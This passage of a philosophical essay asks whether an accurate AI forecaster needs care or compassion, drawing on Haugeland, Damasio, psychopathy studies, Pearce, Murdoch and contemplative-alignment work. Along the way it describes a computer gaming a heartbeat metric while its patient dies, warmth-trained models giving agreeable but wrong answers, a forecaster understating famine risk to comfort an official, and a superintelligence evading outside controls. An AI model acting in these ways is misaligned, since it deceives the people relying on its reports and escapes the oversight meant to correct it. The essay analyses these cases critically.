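This method fails if the agency has no settled view for the forecaster to predict. The agency may never have considered how to weigh a death this year against soil damage that will cause hunger in thirty years. A system with its own values could rank the two without asking, though not necessarily well, while a system that relied on the agency's priorities would have to refer the choice to someone, which might take too long in an emergency. Relying on someone else's priorities therefore limits how independently a system can choose what to investigate, but it doesn't make the system's answers less accurate.

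The mathematician David Spivak thinks borrowed goals leave out something important. In *Who cares about a computation?*, Spivak (2026) says that caring about a thing means staying answerable to its actual condition, even when that requires revising the original goal or measure. He imagines a computer that is told to look after a patient, with success defined as detecting a heartbeat. It installs a machine that makes heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. Someone who cared would see that the measure no longer tracked whether the patient was alive and would rush to help.

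The computer in this example has a terrible goal, but its judgment may be excellent. It might correctly assign a 99% chance to the patient's death. If its operators had asked whether the patient was alive, instead of rewarding it for detecting a heartbeat, the same knowledge would have been useful to them. Spivak's example gives people who care a good reason to keep checking what a system's instructions have left out. He adds that language models do poor work unless he keeps watching them, but that is one user's experience, and a lack of skill could explain it just as well as a lack of care.

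### Loving truth and loving people

A forecaster with a full set of weights might still need to want the right answers. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defines a virtue as "a deep and enduring acquired excellence of a person" that combines a characteristic motive with reliable success. In her view, a love of truth underlies intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness, and a motive is an emotion that starts and directs action. A forecaster without emotions would therefore have no intellectual virtues, however accurate it was.

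That follows from Zagzebski's definitions, so the dispute is over whether good judgment must be a virtue in her sense. Ernest Sosa and some other philosophers count any reliable ability to reach the truth as an intellectual virtue, including good eyesight, which needs no motive. Zagzebski's standard also seems too high for ordinary knowledge. *Education a thin concept with a thick skin* repeats the objection that a child can know the cat is on the mat long before acquiring a mature intellectual character.

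Love of truth might still give a person good habits, such as rechecking a convenient figure when nobody is watching. But training can produce similar habits by penalising errors. Engineers fit a weather model to past storms until its errors are small, and nobody supposes that the finished model wants to be right. The comparison is less convincing for a system that spends days choosing searches and abandoning poor leads. Such a system would act much as if it preferred accurate forecasts. If it really had that preference, it would care about something, whether or not it felt anything.

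An AI that loved truth would not necessarily care about people. Zagzebski disagrees. As Heidarifar reconstructs her view, the love of truth derives from moral motives, so anyone who acts from intellectual virtue also acts from moral virtue. Heidarifar replies with counterexamples. Lex Luthor has a real passion for science and also wants to kill Superman. In another case, a moral philosopher does groundbreaking research and listens carefully to his students, but outside the university he yells at people to get what he wants.

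Heidarifar also uses the example of Robert Oppenheimer, claiming that he never publicly regretted helping to build the atomic bomb. This example is weaker, because Oppenheimer reportedly told President Truman that he had blood on his hands, and because a person's regrets are a poor guide to whether he is virtuous. The rude philosopher is a more convincing example because he is realistic. Zagzebski could say that his love of truth is a morally good motive in an otherwise bad man, but that motive wouldn't make him care about the people he yells at.

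These characters all love truth, so they show only that a person can care about truth without caring much about other people. Like Tetlock's tournaments, they don't show whether someone who cared about nothing could judge well.

A love of truth also doesn't settle which truths to look for. Someone who wanted only to know more truths could spend a lifetime counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Machine learning researchers have met a similar problem. If they reward an agent for seeing things it can't predict, it may stop in front of a television showing random static, which stays unpredictable. They can instead reward the agent for improving its predictions, which it can't do with static, but it could still keep improving its predictions about sand.

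### Haugeland's argument about language

A forecaster has to understand language before it can answer a question or weigh a report. The philosopher John Haugeland argued in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that understanding language requires caring, writing that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn".

Haugeland described four ways the meaning of a text depends on something larger than its individual words. The simplest involves a system of rules. A chess move, for example, makes sense only given the rules and the earlier moves. Another involves common sense. To understand "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet," a reader needs to know that people put wet coats where they can drip.

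A reader also has to keep track of a situation. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, repeats Haugeland's story about Khoja, who sees the moon in a well and tries to fish it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock and comes loose, and he falls on his back. He looks up and is proud to see the moon back in the sky. No single sentence explains his mistake, so the reader has to work out what he believes.

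Haugeland called the last kind of dependence existential holism. His example was a friend whose pet rat, frightened by a dog, ran up the leg of her jeans. She "very sheepishly" let down her jeans to rescue it, and passers-by applauded. German has different words for the simple, stupid and bashful senses of "sheepish", so a translator has to see that she was embarrassed. Haugeland thought that appreciating her embarrassment required a sense of oneself that events could awkwardly compromise. He thought computers had no such sense, so nothing could matter to them.

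The example doesn't show that much. To choose the right German word, a translator has to know that people are usually embarrassed to take down their jeans in public. Being able to feel embarrassment is one way to learn this, but reading thousands of stories about embarrassed people might be another.

In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) defends the conclusion but accepts that language models now handle rules, common sense and situations about as well as Haugeland required. Asked about the raincoat, ChatGPT correctly answered that the coat was wet and explained that a wet bathtub would be no reason to leave a coat there. Researchers also concede that language models have beaten the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests ambiguous pronouns like the one in the raincoat sentence.

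Lemelin replies that equal performance isn't equal understanding. He thinks caring transforms a being's other abilities, and so isn't a component that engineers could add to a machine that already understands everything else. On his view, a person and a language model that give the same answer are exercising different abilities. He takes his account of caring from Martin Heidegger, who held that people's own existence always matters to them. People inherit a past, deal with the present and see themselves in terms of what they might become. Caring also involves taking responsibility. A biologist who cares will question results that don't replicate, and may have to give up the whole framework her career depends on.

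If this kind of understanding makes no difference to a system's answers, a forecaster could lack it and be just as accurate. Haugeland's essay originally suggested that it would make a difference. According to the Lancaster notes, he thought language was a good test of a machine's intelligence partly because the test was clear. The test is whether a text enables the machine to answer the questions it would enable competent people to answer. Language models now do well on that test with many texts, so anyone who still denies that they understand needs a different test.

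Mathematics and forecasting are harder tests of Haugeland's view than the raincoat example. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and the best AI forecasters are now roughly level with the best people. Haugeland could accept the mathematical result fairly easily, because he made an exception for highly restricted domains such as chess, and fixed rules determine whether a proof is valid much as they determine whether a chess move is legal. Forecasting is harder to reconcile with his view. To predict whether a government will fall, a system may have to interpret boasts, threats and face-saving lies. If only a being with pride of its own could understand these, we would expect language models to do badly on such questions.

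A defender of the view that understanding requires caring can reply that language models learned from people who cared about what they wrote, and that the models rely on those people's understanding rather than having their own. That may be how the models acquired their ability, but it doesn't follow that they must care to use it. It's also uncertain whether these models are indifferent, and if training has given them preferences, their success is weaker evidence of what an indifferent system could do.

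Researchers don't agree on how much current models understand either. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues write that language models appear to have some understanding of language. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that they have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, including multistep reasoning, but lack both the stable internal state and the embodiment that human-like understanding needs. Accurate forecasting seems to require only functional understanding.

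Lemelin's account does suggest one way caring might affect accuracy. Perhaps only someone who takes responsibility for a framework will abandon it when it fails. But a forecaster could prepare for such failures by assigning some probability to all its models being wrong. If that probability starts at 1%, and the forecaster then sees data that are 200 times as likely if the models are all wrong as if they are not, it rises to 67%. Caring can also make someone slower to abandon a failed framework. A scientist whose identity depends on a theory has a strong reason to explain away the evidence against it.

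### Patients who knew but chose badly

Some of the best-known evidence that good decisions need emotion comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio's studies of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. These patients' intelligence was largely intact, but their emotional reactions were impaired and they made poor decisions in everyday life.

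In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes asking one of these patients to choose between two dates for his next appointment. The man spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio suggested the second date, the man accepted it at once. He seems to have had trouble judging when more thinking was no longer worthwhile, which is a problem of selection.

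Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. People learn from experience to associate possible outcomes with emotional signals, often felt in the body. These signals warn people off some options and draw them toward others, and can do so without the person being aware of them. Damasio and his colleagues developed the Iowa gambling task partly to test this. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins money, but some also carry an unpredictable penalty.

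| Decks | Gain per card | Penalties per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues summarise their 1997 experiment. They stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they knew, and measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Players without brain damage reported a hunch about the decks at around the 50th card, on average, and could explain which were good at around the 80th. Before they had a hunch, they had already started to prefer the good decks and to show a skin response just before risky choices. The patients showed no such response and kept choosing badly, including several who had worked out which decks were bad.

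Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, questioned whether players chose well before they knew why. They repeated the task with people who had no brain damage. The original questions produced much the same results, but more detailed questions showed that most players knew a good deal about the decks much earlier. Players reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. If players already knew which decks were better, they didn't need an unconscious signal to guide them.

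Maia and McClelland also suggested that the patients may choose badly because they struggle to reverse an early preference. Bad decks can look attractive until the large penalties arrive, so players have to change their minds, and some patients with this kind of damage have trouble doing this. Bechara and colleagues reply that stopping a habit itself requires an emotional signal. They add that their hypothesis concerns the role of emotion and doesn't depend on players being unaware of what they know. Maia and McClelland's experiment can't settle the disagreement, because it included no patients and didn't measure skin responses.

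Later work has weakened the case for bodily signals. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* describes an experiment by Fernie and Tunney in which people played well even though their skin responses before a choice didn't distinguish good decks from bad ones. The paper's own tests, which used a task with payoffs that changed over time, also failed to support the hypothesis. The gambling task itself has been a standard clinical assessment since 2007, according to Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*.

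Even if Damasio is right about human brains, the task measures what people choose, not how accurately they estimate probabilities. The patients who identified the bad decks had accurate beliefs about them but didn't act on those beliefs. If anything, they are evidence that a person can know the odds without the usual emotional response. Bechara and colleagues also acknowledge that such patients make better decisions than other people in certain tasks, because emotions can mislead. The patient who struggled to choose a date had driven to Damasio's laboratory on icy roads the day before, and Damasio thought the patient's lack of panic had helped him drive safely.

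The results may not apply to machines. Human brains evolved to use emotional signals, so damage to the system that handles those signals may disrupt many other abilities, but a machine may not need such signals in the first place. A simple program could keep a running average for each deck, and after enough cards it would find that A and B lose about $25 a card while C and D gain about $25. Although it would need a goal, such as winning money, to choose a deck, it could calculate the averages without one.

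In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that emotions, desires and a sense of self are closely bound up with human intelligence, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a separable "pure rationality". This is a good reason not to assume that engineers can remove emotion from a human-like mind and leave its judgment intact. It is weaker evidence about a system that never had emotions, since the research she cites is about human beings. She also objected that imagined superintelligences lacked basic common sense, a more serious problem for AI in 2021 than it is now.

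### Care as the driver of intelligence

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski, Levin and colleagues, 2022) treats care as more basic than emotion. It defines stress as the gap between a system's current state and its best state, care as concern to relieve stress, and intelligence as the capacity to find and pursue ways of relieving it. By these definitions, a bacterium that moves towards sugar has a little care and a little intelligence, because neither requires self-awareness.

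In one theory, systems differ in the size of their "cognitive light cone", which is how far their goals can reach in space and time. A bacterium is concerned with sugar nearby. A dog probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months, while people can have goals that extend beyond their own lifetimes. On this theory, intelligence grew over evolution as living things acquired larger goals.

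The main reply is that the theory defines intelligence in terms of goals, which builds in a link between intelligence and care. That definition may suit organisms, which have to act to stay alive, but it fits a forecaster badly. A system that accurately predicted famines across Africa years ahead, but had no goal beyond answering the current question, would have a smaller light cone than a dog. Doctor and colleagues distinguish what a system can sense or affect from what it cares about, and they accept that other theories could start from information processing instead. Measured by information processing, the forecaster could be far more intelligent than the dog. Conversely, a paperclip maximiser with plans for the whole galaxy would have an enormous light cone but no concern for anyone's welfare.

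Doctor and colleagues also connect care with compassion. They say that including other beings' stress among one's own goals necessarily enlarges the light cone and so increases intelligence. Their model is the Bodhisattva, who in Buddhist tradition vows to achieve awakening for the sake of all sentient beings. They think this change requires only that sensors that once monitored a system's own state also take in information about others.

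One example given for a link between understanding and caring comes from the body. Some neighbouring cells share channels called gap junctions, which let signals pass directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. A cell that receives a calcium signal after an injury can't tell whether it or its neighbour was injured, so the cells respond together. But this works because the signal doesn't identify its source, whereas a famine forecaster knows that the hunger in its reports is someone else's. A militia commander besieging a town may follow reports of hunger there closely because he wants to know when the town will surrender. Better information would improve his prediction without making him more willing to let food in.

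## Compassion and the understanding of suffering

The militia commander besieging a town knows something about suffering but does not want to relieve it. Some philosophers and Buddhist writers think his knowledge must be shallow, because anyone who really understood what hunger does to a person would want to stop it. If they are right, the indifferent famine forecaster also lacks some understanding of suffering, which might make its forecasts worse.

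### The elements of compassion

Strauss, Lever Taylor and colleagues (2016) reviewed definitions of compassion from psychology, healthcare and Buddhism in *What is Compassion and How Can We Measure it?* and proposed that compassion has five elements. *Mind full of kindness* classes the first two as cognitive, the next two as affective and the last as motivational.

| Element | Kind | What it would mean for the famine forecaster |
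|---|---|---|
| Recognising suffering | Cognitive | Identifying correctly that people are starving |
| Understanding that all human beings suffer | Cognitive | Knowing that anyone in the district's position would starve |
| Feeling empathy for the person suffering | Affective | Sharing some of their distress |
| Tolerating the uncomfortable feelings that suffering arouses | Affective | Coping with its own distress at the reports |
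| Acting, or wanting to act, to relieve the suffering | Motivational | Wanting people to get food |

The forecaster could have both cognitive elements without feeling anything or wanting anyone to get food. Strauss and colleagues include tolerance because people who identify too strongly with a sufferer may look away to protect themselves. An analyst who can't bear to open another report about dying children may forecast badly. A system that felt no distress would keep reading, so it wouldn't need tolerance.

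In *Development and Psychometric Properties of the Sussex-Oxford Compassion Scales (SOCS)*, Gu, Baer and colleagues (2019) wrote questionnaires based on the definition and found that people's answers supported its five-part structure. This suggests the elements are distinguishable, though a questionnaire can't show that anyone has the first two and entirely lacks the fifth.

Strauss and colleagues describe both cognitive empathy, which is understanding how someone else feels, and affective empathy, which is sharing those feelings. Neither includes a wish to help, so someone who shares a stranger's terror may run away. Compassion adds the wish to relieve suffering, and it applies only to suffering, whereas people can also empathise with joy or anger.

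*Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes building Buddhist insights into AI, treats compassion as basically an orientation towards reducing suffering, not a particular feeling. An AI that felt nothing but consistently worked to reduce suffering could count as compassionate on this account, though it would lack at least one element of the five-part definition.

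### People who understand without being moved

Psychologists have studied whether people with psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation and impulsiveness, can understand others' suffering without being concerned about it. Chang, Tillem and colleagues (2021) explain in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* that the standard assessment rates people from 0 to 2 on each of 20 items, and that US clinicians diagnose psychopathy at a total score of 30 or more. About 1% of the general population and 15–25% of adult prisoners reach that score.

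In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other people while they watched films of hands touching in emotional ways, such as lovingly or painfully. The researchers also scanned them while they received similar touches. When the offenders simply watched, brain regions involved in experiencing such touches responded less strongly than in the comparison group. The difference was much smaller when the researchers asked everyone to feel with the people in the films.

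Earlier studies often missed this possibility. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that most of them recorded how people reacted while passively looking at pictures. Such a study can show that a person doesn't respond to suffering, but not that the person is unable to.

Meffert's experiment was mainly about sharing feelings. Drayton and colleagues tested perspective-taking in 2018 with 106 male prisoners in the US. The men saw pictures of a room with dots on the walls and a human figure facing one wall, and had to say how many dots either they or the figure could see. If there are three dots but one is behind the figure, most people are slower or less accurate at saying that they see three, because they can't help registering that the figure sees two. Psychologists call this altercentric interference.

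When asked to report what the figure saw, the prisoners with psychopathy performed much like the others. But when they had to report what they saw themselves, the figure's view interfered less than usual. They could take another perspective on request, but they didn't do it automatically. Prisoners who showed less interference also tended to have more assault charges.

This supports the claim that the ability to understand others doesn't depend on caring about them, but it also suggests that people who don't care may use the ability less. According to *Thinking about Others' Minds*, Drayton and colleagues proposed that people with psychopathy take another's perspective when it serves a goal and otherwise ignore it, which may keep them from noticing other people's needs. Ignoring the figure helped the prisoners when they were asked about their own view. A forecaster would be at a serious disadvantage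 if it ignored the perspective of the women who collect water because nobody had told it to consider them.

The experiment doesn't show whether indifference leads people to ignore other perspectives or a habit of ignoring them makes it easier to stay indifferent. The dot task may also measure something simpler than perspective-taking. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* describes a study in which an arrow or a two-coloured block also caused interference, although a human figure caused the most. Part of the effect may come from anything that points in a direction. In another experiment described in the same paper, white participants took the view of a white figure more often than that of a Black one, so people without psychopathy also leave out some perspectives.

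*Feeling, caring, knowing* reports a similar separation in boys. Those with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less about a victim's feelings after hurting someone than boys with autism or comparison boys said they would. The difference was clearest when the aggression was a deliberate way to get something. The boys with psychopathic tendencies also cared less about their own feelings in these situations. The boys with autism instead had trouble working out what other people were thinking.

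### Does callousness make people worse at reading minds?

The largest review of the evidence, *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023), gives less support to the idea that understanding suffering can be separated from caring about it. It combined 42 studies of 7,463 people and found that those with more psychopathic traits were worse at working out both what others think and what they feel, among prisoners and the general public alike. The link was stronger for manipulativeness and callousness than for impulsive and antisocial traits, so it isn't just a result of impulsive people rushing through tests.

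Chang and colleagues had instead concluded from the literature that people with psychopathy understand other people's thoughts normally and have trouble with feelings only when a task is complicated. In one study they describe, adults with psychopathy could tell that one cartoon character loved an object, but had difficulty relating one character's feelings to another's. In a second study, callous adolescents did worse than others at saying what people felt in a 15-minute film of a dinner party. The pooled result from Song and colleagues is the better evidence on understanding thoughts, because it combines many small studies that might each have missed a modest difference.

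In at least one recent study, however, adults who described themselves as more callous did better on a test of interpreting social situations (Dolan, 2025, *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind reading ability. One result was particularly surprising*). One result can't outweigh 42 studies, but it fits the idea that some callous people understand others very well.

Callous people may score lower on average because they don't try as hard on these tests. They may also have had less practice, since a child who isn't interested in how others feel will spend less time working it out. Or the same unusual pattern of attention could cause both the callousness and the errors. If practice is the reason, we can infer little from the finding about a forecaster that learned from millions of people's descriptions of their own thoughts, because its training would have given it that practice whether or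 not it cared.

Everyone in these studies cared about something. People with psychopathy want money, status and excitement, and those wants give them reasons to understand others. The studies are therefore more relevant to a paperclip maximiser than to a predictor with no preferences.

### Fully knowing what pain is like

The philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, would say that the clever psychopath still doesn't fully understand his victims. Pearce thinks that a complete intelligence would understand other minds' experiences from the inside, and that this would change what it wanted. His argument can be set out in four steps:

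1. To know fully what agony is like, a mind has to grasp how it feels to the person who has it.
2. Part of how agony feels is that it is terrible and has to stop.
3. Whose agony it is makes no difference to how terrible it is.
4. So a mind that fully knew someone else's agony would be moved to stop it, as it would be moved to stop its own.

Pearce compares this with mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else touched. Someone who felt every blow he gave would have a strong reason not to hit anyone. On this view, most people are cruel or indifferent partly because they can't perceive other people's pain as vividly as their own. Atiq argues similarly that a lack of acquaintance with suffering can explain indifference to it. His argument is weaker because he doesn't have to claim that acquaintance would always produce concern.

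The sadist is the obvious counterexample. He has to know what hurts, and he would be disappointed to learn that his victim had gone numb. He wants her pain to continue because he understands that it is terrible for her. If he can understand this and still want her to suffer, the fourth step doesn't follow from the first three.

Pearce could reply that the torturer has only a faint idea of his victim's pain. If he felt it as she does, he would stop at once, just as he would drop a hot pan. That is probably true, but he might stop only because he was now in agony. An anaesthetic that worked only on him would then end his agony without easing hers. Feeling pain gives someone a motive to end it, but it doesn't follow that knowing about another person's pain does the same.

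The third step is meant to fill this gap. Many people would agree that a stranger's agony is as bad as their own, but they still take more trouble to avoid their own. To complete the argument, Pearce needs to show that a mind that clearly saw the two as equally bad would have to act on it. That depends on whether moral judgments necessarily motivate whoever makes them, which is a separate dispute.

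Brain scans provide some evidence that real people resemble the sadist, though history provides much clearer evidence of sadism. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, imagining another person in pain did not evoke empathy in offenders with psychopathy, which fits poorly with Meffert's finding that a simple request made their responses more normal. Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Different patterns of connectivity between brain regions involved in empathic arousal* (2025), a summary for the public, describes offenders high in psychopathy who showed more activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, when they imagined others in pain. The researchers thought that some of these men might find other people's pain rewarding. But the region is also active when people pursue many kinds of goals, so the scans can't establish that the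 men were enjoying themselves.

The argument also depends on a very demanding idea of full knowledge. If fully knowing a pain means having it, a midwife who has delivered a thousand babies but never given birth doesn't fully know what labour is like. She can still predict when a woman will ask for pain relief. The famine forecaster could likewise learn how hunger changes people's decisions from records of what they did and what they said about it.

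Personal experience might help when such records don't exist. Suppose a new drug causes an unfamiliar kind of misery that patients haven't yet described. Someone who had taken the drug would immediately expect many patients to stop taking it. A forecaster without that experience would have to infer this from the drug's chemistry or wait for the first reports, which could make its early forecasts worse. But the advantage comes from having felt the misery, not from wanting to spare others from it, since a sadist who had taken the drug would make the same prediction.

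### Loving attention

Iris Murdoch's argument is about seeing individual people clearly and doesn't rely on feeling their pain. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she describes a mother-in-law, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, undignified and childish, though she is too well mannered to show it. Over time M admits to herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. She comes to see D as simple and spontaneous rather than vulgar and undignified. D hasn't changed, and may even have moved abroad or died, so the whole change is in M.

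Murdoch thinks people's main obstacle to seeing others accurately is the self, with its fears, vanities and resentments. She thinks they overcome it by attending to the other person patiently and for that person's own sake. She borrows the word "attention" from Simone Weil and describes it as "a just and loving gaze". If she is right about both the obstacle and how people overcome it, someone who doesn't love people will tend to misjudge them.

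The first premise is plausible for human beings, because jealousy distorts judgment and people often need to correct for it. But a system without vanity or jealousy wouldn't have M's problem, so it wouldn't need her remedy. A system that learned from human writing might still have picked up M's kind of snobbery from it. A developer could try to reduce that by checking the system's judgments of people against how those people turned out.

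The second premise is harder to assess because love also distorts judgment. Parents overrate their children, and M may have replaced an unfair opinion of D with a flattering one. Murdoch acknowledges that M could be deceiving herself and may have had other motives, including love for her son and reluctance to think he had made a mistake. Murdoch could answer that infatuation isn't real love, because a person who really loves someone sees them as they are. But if she defines love as accurate attention, then accurate attention requires love by definition, and the famine forecaster might love everyone in the district without caring whether they live. If love includes wanting the other person's good, she needs a further reason to think nobody could see accurately without love.

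People with hostile motives sometimes pay close attention. An interrogator may study a prisoner for weeks and learn things about him that his family never noticed. Murdoch's best answer is that the interrogator sees only what he can use. He may know which threat will make the prisoner talk but never notice that the prisoner is funny. This fits the proposal that people with psychopathy take another's perspective only when it helps them.

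No one could check much of what M comes to see, either. Calling D vulgar or refreshingly simple is partly an evaluation, and both descriptions could lead to the same predictions about what she will do next. If M's new view helped her predict how D would cope with a crisis, a forecaster could learn the same thing from D's past behaviour. But even if it didn't help her predict anything, seeing D this way would matter a great deal in a mother-in-law, and the forecaster would still lack it.

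### Interdependence and care

Laukkonen and colleagues offer a third argument that understanding leads to care. They start from the Buddhist idea that the boundary between oneself and others is a mental construction, useful in practice but not fundamental. They argue that a mind that fully understood this would see no basic line between its own welfare and anyone else's, since the insight "logically equates the suffering of others to the suffering of oneself". Such a mind would already want to protect itself, so it would protect others too. They hope that designers could give a superintelligence this understanding instead of relying on outside controls, which it might learn to evade.

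The argument works only for a mind that already cares about itself. A predictor with no preferences could accept that its own suffering and other people's matter equally and remain indifferent to both. A mind that does have preferences could also reach equal concern the wrong way, by caring less about itself instead of more about everyone else.

Depending on someone is also different from sharing their interests. The militia commander may depend on the district's farmers to feed his men, and know that he does. That gives him a reason to keep the farmers alive until the harvest, but not to let them keep any of it. A paperclip maximiser would depend on human steelworkers in the same way until it had robots to replace them. Understanding these relationships more deeply would help both exploit people more efficiently.

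Laukkonen and colleagues could say that the commander understands interdependence only intellectually. They recognise that a person or system can grasp the ideas without absorbing them deeply enough to act with compassion, and they call this "Cold Wisdom". But if understanding counts as deep only when it leads to compassion, then compassion is part of the definition, and the argument no longer shows that understanding produces it.

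They also concede that the insights may not be enough to make an AI benevolent, and add "boundless care" as a separate principle. One of their mathematical sketches represents this care as a number that controls how much weight the AI gives to signs of other beings' distress. A designer who could raise this number could probably also lower it, so care would be added to the system's model of the world rather than result from that model being accurate.

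Giving too much weight to signs of suffering could make the model less accurate. Suppose distress calls from a district suggest that 60% of households are hungry, and an equally reliable survey suggests 20%. If the two sources are independent, the best simple estimate is 40%. A system that gave the distress calls three times as much weight, because it cared about the callers, would estimate 50%. It would do better to estimate 40% and care more about the households that are hungry.

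The human evidence for the argument is limited. Laukkonen and colleagues cite reviews that link meditation with more compassion, particularly when the training includes moral reflection. They acknowledge that few studies have measured whether an experience of oneness with others makes people behave better, and that some spiritual teachers misuse such insights. In their pilot test, asking GPT-4o to reflect on the contemplative principles improved its results on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The prompts included care as one of the principles, so the test can't show that understanding alone caused the improvement.

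### AI that sounds compassionate

Chatbots are now very good at producing language that people associate with compassion. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants in total. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies from people and from a version of GPT-4. Participants then rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5.

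In the first experiment, the human replies came from the five of ten writers whom a panel had judged most compassionate. Their replies scored 3.50 on average, and GPT-4's scored 4.08. In the third, the human writers were trained volunteers from a crisis helpline, whose replies scored 3.47 to GPT-4's 4.08. GPT-4 led by 0.83 points when participants didn't know which replies came from the AI, and by 0.38 when they did. It did especially well when replying to accounts of bad experiences.

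The replies were short and written, whereas helpline volunteers normally talk to callers on the phone, so the comparison probably didn't show the volunteers at their best. The participants were also judging replies to somebody else. A person in distress might react differently, particularly after several months of talking to the same system.

Even a perfect version of this study could show only that the replies expressed compassion. Participants rated whether a reply reflected the writer's emotional state, whether it was compassionate and whether it was impersonal. A good score is fairly strong evidence of the first of the five elements, recognising suffering, since it is hard to write a fitting reply without recognising what is wrong. It is much weaker evidence of the last, wanting to help, because a reader can't tell from one reply whether its author wanted to. Ovsyannikova and colleagues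 don't claim that the AI felt anything. If the AI didn't care, their results are a striking example of recognising suffering without compassion, but they can't establish that it didn't care.

A second group of experiments tested how making a model sound warmer affects its accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style, keeping the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers.

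| Test | Increase in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The warm models' error rates were 7.43 points higher than the original models' on average, which is below the abstract's range of 10 to 30 points. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, so the increase was about 60% in relative terms. The gap was largest when the user seemed vulnerable. It was 11.9 points when a message expressed sadness, compared with 6.8 for the plain question. When users stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. When a message included a statement about how much was at stake, the gap was 7.41 points, almost the same as the average.

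Ibrahim and colleagues then looked for other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but the average effect fell only to 6.99 points after adjusting for length. Training two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style produced changes in their error rates ranging from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Instructing these two models to be warm, instead of training them, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

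The cold-style result is good evidence that warmth, rather than retraining in general, caused the errors. But it doesn't show that compassion makes an AI's judgment worse, because the researchers changed the models' style and measured warmth by how much more likely a text was to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said". A compassionate doctor doesn't agree with a frightened patient who is wrong about his medicine. Strauss and colleagues note that compassion can involve "tough love" that isn't kind in the moment. The warm models told sad people what they wanted to hear, which is more like avoiding an awkward conversation than trying to relieve suffering.

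The models' judgment may not have worsened even though their answers did. They scored nearly as well as before on standard tests of knowledge, so they may have had the right answer available and given a more agreeable one. People also soften the truth to protect a relationship, and the models may have learned from human writing that warmth and reassurance go together. Either way, the user gets a worse answer. If a famine forecaster accurately estimated a 30% chance of famine but told a worried official 10% to make her feel better, its accurate estimate would be no use to her.

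### Is a warm tone evidence of compassion?

How strongly a warm tone suggests that a system cares depends on how often a system that didn't care would also sound warm. Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to care or not. If nobody had trained it to sound warm, it might do so 60% of the time if it cared and 10% of the time if it didn't. A warm reply would then raise the person's credence that it cares from 50% to 86%. But if developers had trained it to sound warm, the figures might be 95% and 90%, and the same reply would raise the credence only to about 51%. A cold tone from a system trained to be concise would be similarly weak evidence that it doesn't care.

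The dot task suggests a better test because it measures what people do when nobody has asked them to consider anyone else. A researcher could ask an AI system for the chance of heavy rain and include, among the weather reports, a message from a family trapped by floodwater. A system that gave an accurate probability and didn't mention the family would resemble the prisoners who could see the figure's view but didn't take it into account. A system that raised the alarm might care about the family, or might have learned from its training that people approve of such warnings. If it still raised the alarm in situations unlike any in its training data, and where doing so lowered its score, the second explanation would be less likely but still possible.

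## Moral knowledge and moral motivation

Pearce's argument about agony needed the further claim that a mind which saw a stranger's agony as no less bad than its own would have to act accordingly. A broader version of that claim is that a superintelligence would work out what is right, just as it would work out everything else, and then do it, whether or not it felt anyone's pain. If that is true, the famine forecaster couldn't stay indifferent once it was good enough at moral reasoning.

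### The convergence argument

The argument has four premises:

1. There are moral truths, for example that it is wrong to let people starve when one could easily feed them.
2. A superb inquirer would find these truths.
3. Judging that something is right motivates whoever makes the judgment to do it.
4. In a superb inquirer, that motivation would prevail over its other goals.

If all four premises are true, every sufficiently good inquirer would end up doing what is right. If any one is false, the argument fails. Without moral truths, there would be nothing to find, and if inquiry couldn't uncover them, the system would miss them. A system that found them but wasn't motivated by them could keep making paperclips, as could one that was slightly motivated by them but wanted paperclips more.

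Even someone who finds each premise plausible should be cautious about the conclusion. If she gives the first premise an 80% chance, and each later premise an 80% chance provided that the earlier ones are true, she should give only about a 41% chance to all four being true.

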